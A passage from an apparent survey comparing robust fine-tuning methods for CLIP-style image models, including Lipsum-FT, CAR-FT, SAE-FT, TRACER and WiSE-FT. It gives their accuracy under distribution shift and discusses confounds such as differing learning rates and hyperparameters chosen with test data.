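| Lipsum-FT | Nam and colleagues | 83.3 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 49.9 | – | 62.7 | +0.6 |
| Masked images | Xiao and colleagues | 82.4 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 57.9 | 64.6 | +1.6 |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | – | 64.6 | +1.5 |
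| TRACER | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 65.5 | +1.9 |
| Simplicity penalty | Zhang and colleagues | 82.2 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | +0.5 |

Mao and colleagues' zero-shot model scores 29.8% on ObjectNet, compared with about 54% in other teams' papers. They list all of ObjectNet's 313 classes, while the other teams probably used the 113 that overlap with ImageNet's.

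None of the methods keeps as much as a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for several of them the remainder is within sampling error of zero. The simplicity penalty hardly changes effective robustness on this dataset, because it raises accuracy there by about as much as the baseline trend predicts from the gain in ImageNet accuracy.

The rows are also not fully comparable because the papers used different learning rates. Mao and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used 0.00003, while Nam and colleagues, Morelli and colleagues and Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used 0.00001. Accuracy under shift is so sensitive to the learning rate that this probably explains much of the difference between the two rows for ordinary fine-tuning. It also makes improvements look larger in papers with a weak baseline. For example, CAR-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 9.0 points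 in Mao and colleagues' experiments but by 2.3 points in Nam and colleagues' repetition.

Published averages for LP-FT on this model vary even more, from 53.3% (Nam and colleagues) to 61.3% (Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, who give 59.4% in another table of the same paper). That spread is larger than most of the differences between methods.

### Comparing at equal accuracy and after interpolation

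WiSE-FT takes almost no extra compute, so it matters whether these methods still help someone who would use it anyway. Nam and colleagues report the data for Lipsum-FT. Each cell shows ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under shift.

| Mixing coefficient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interpolation) | 82.8 / 57.1 | 83.3 / 62.7 |
| 0.9 | 83.2 / 59.3 | 83.0 / 63.3 |
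| 0.8 | 83.1 / 61.0 | 82.6 / 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 82.8 / 62.2 | 81.8 / 63.9 |
| 0.6 | 82.1 / 63.1 | 80.9 / 63.9 |
| 0.5 | 80.9 / 63.5 | 79.6 / 63.7 |

When both models score about 83.2% on ImageNet, Lipsum-FT is 3.4 points more accurate under shift than the interpolated ordinary model. The lead shrinks to 0.4 points when both score 80.9%. On DomainNet, Lipsum-FT has no lead, as both models average a little over 60% on the other styles when they score about 87.8% on photographs. Lipsum-FT is therefore mainly useful to people who don't want to give up any in-distribution accuracy.

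CAR-FT's advantage shrinks in the same way. With ObjectNet included, it led ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift by 8.2 points before interpolation and by 0.8 points afterwards, when it also led by 0.4 points on ImageNet. It also improved model soups by 0.7 or 0.8 points under shift.

Xiao and colleagues found that interpolation hardly helped their masked-image models, and that any gain under shift came with lower ImageNet accuracy. They suggest that their training moves the weights out of the region where averaging works well. Another possible explanation, based on the linear result, is that feature matching already provides most of the benefit of interpolation. Even so, their method does modestly better under shift than WiSE-FT at equal ImageNet accuracy. At 82.4% on ImageNet, it averages 63.3% under shift with ObjectNet included, while Wortsman and colleagues' interpolated model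 averages 61.9%.

SAE-FT and TRACER also appear to be more robust than WiSE-FT at equal ImageNet accuracy. Nam and colleagues' interpolated model scores 82.8% on ImageNet and averages 62.2% under shift, 2.4 points below SAE-FT and 3.3 below TRACER. However, these results come from different teams, and the main TRACER tables omit WiSE-FT. Morelli and colleagues ran both SAE-FT and WiSE-FT on SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, and SAE-FT scored 0.5 points higher on ImageNet but only 0.2 higher under shift.

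### Tuning on the test sets

A method is useful in practice only if people can choose its settings without seeing the shifted images. Xiao and colleagues come closest to this standard. They used 10,240 held-out ImageNet training images to decide when to stop training and how much of each image to mask, but they don't explain why the penalty has a weight of 30. Nam and colleagues chose checkpoints by ImageNet validation accuracy, which avoids using shifted data but slightly inflates their ImageNet scores.

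Morelli and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by a search, but do not say which data they used. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy among the values they report would have led to a weaker penalty, with 83.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% under shift, a small difference from the results with the penalty they chose. The design of the autoencoder matters more. Allowing 32 dictionary entries per image instead of 16, without retuning the penalty, lowered average accuracy under shift to 60.7%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have led to the better design, with 16 entries.

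CAR-FT averaged 78.5% on DomainBed, against 72.2% for ordinary training, but for three of the five datasets its context descriptions name every style, including the one held out for testing. A user who doesn't know what kind of images to expect could not write those descriptions. They don't explain all of CAR-FT's advantage, because it also gained 9.6 points on a set of wildlife photographs for which Mao and colleagues used generic templates.

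All these teams also report results on the same few ImageNet shift sets. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had distorted the ranking of models on ImageNet, but those models often differed by several points. The averages for WiSE-FT, masked images and SAE-FT are within 0.2 points of each other, and the sampling error on a single model's average is about ±0.4 points. Design choices that suit these images could easily determine how the three methods rank.

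The gains are less consistent on data other than ImageNet. CaRot, which like TRACER combines a contrastive loss with distillation from a moving teacher, had the second-best average after TRACER on the five ImageNet shift sets in Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' comparison. But in the scores that Morelli and colleagues compiled, it was 6.4 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam's new cameras and 13.4 points worse in the hardest region of the satellite images. WiSE-FT with equal weights also lost 4.8 points on iWildCam with ViT-B/16, although it had helped the largest CLIP model there. SAE-FT did about 2.5 points better than ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets.
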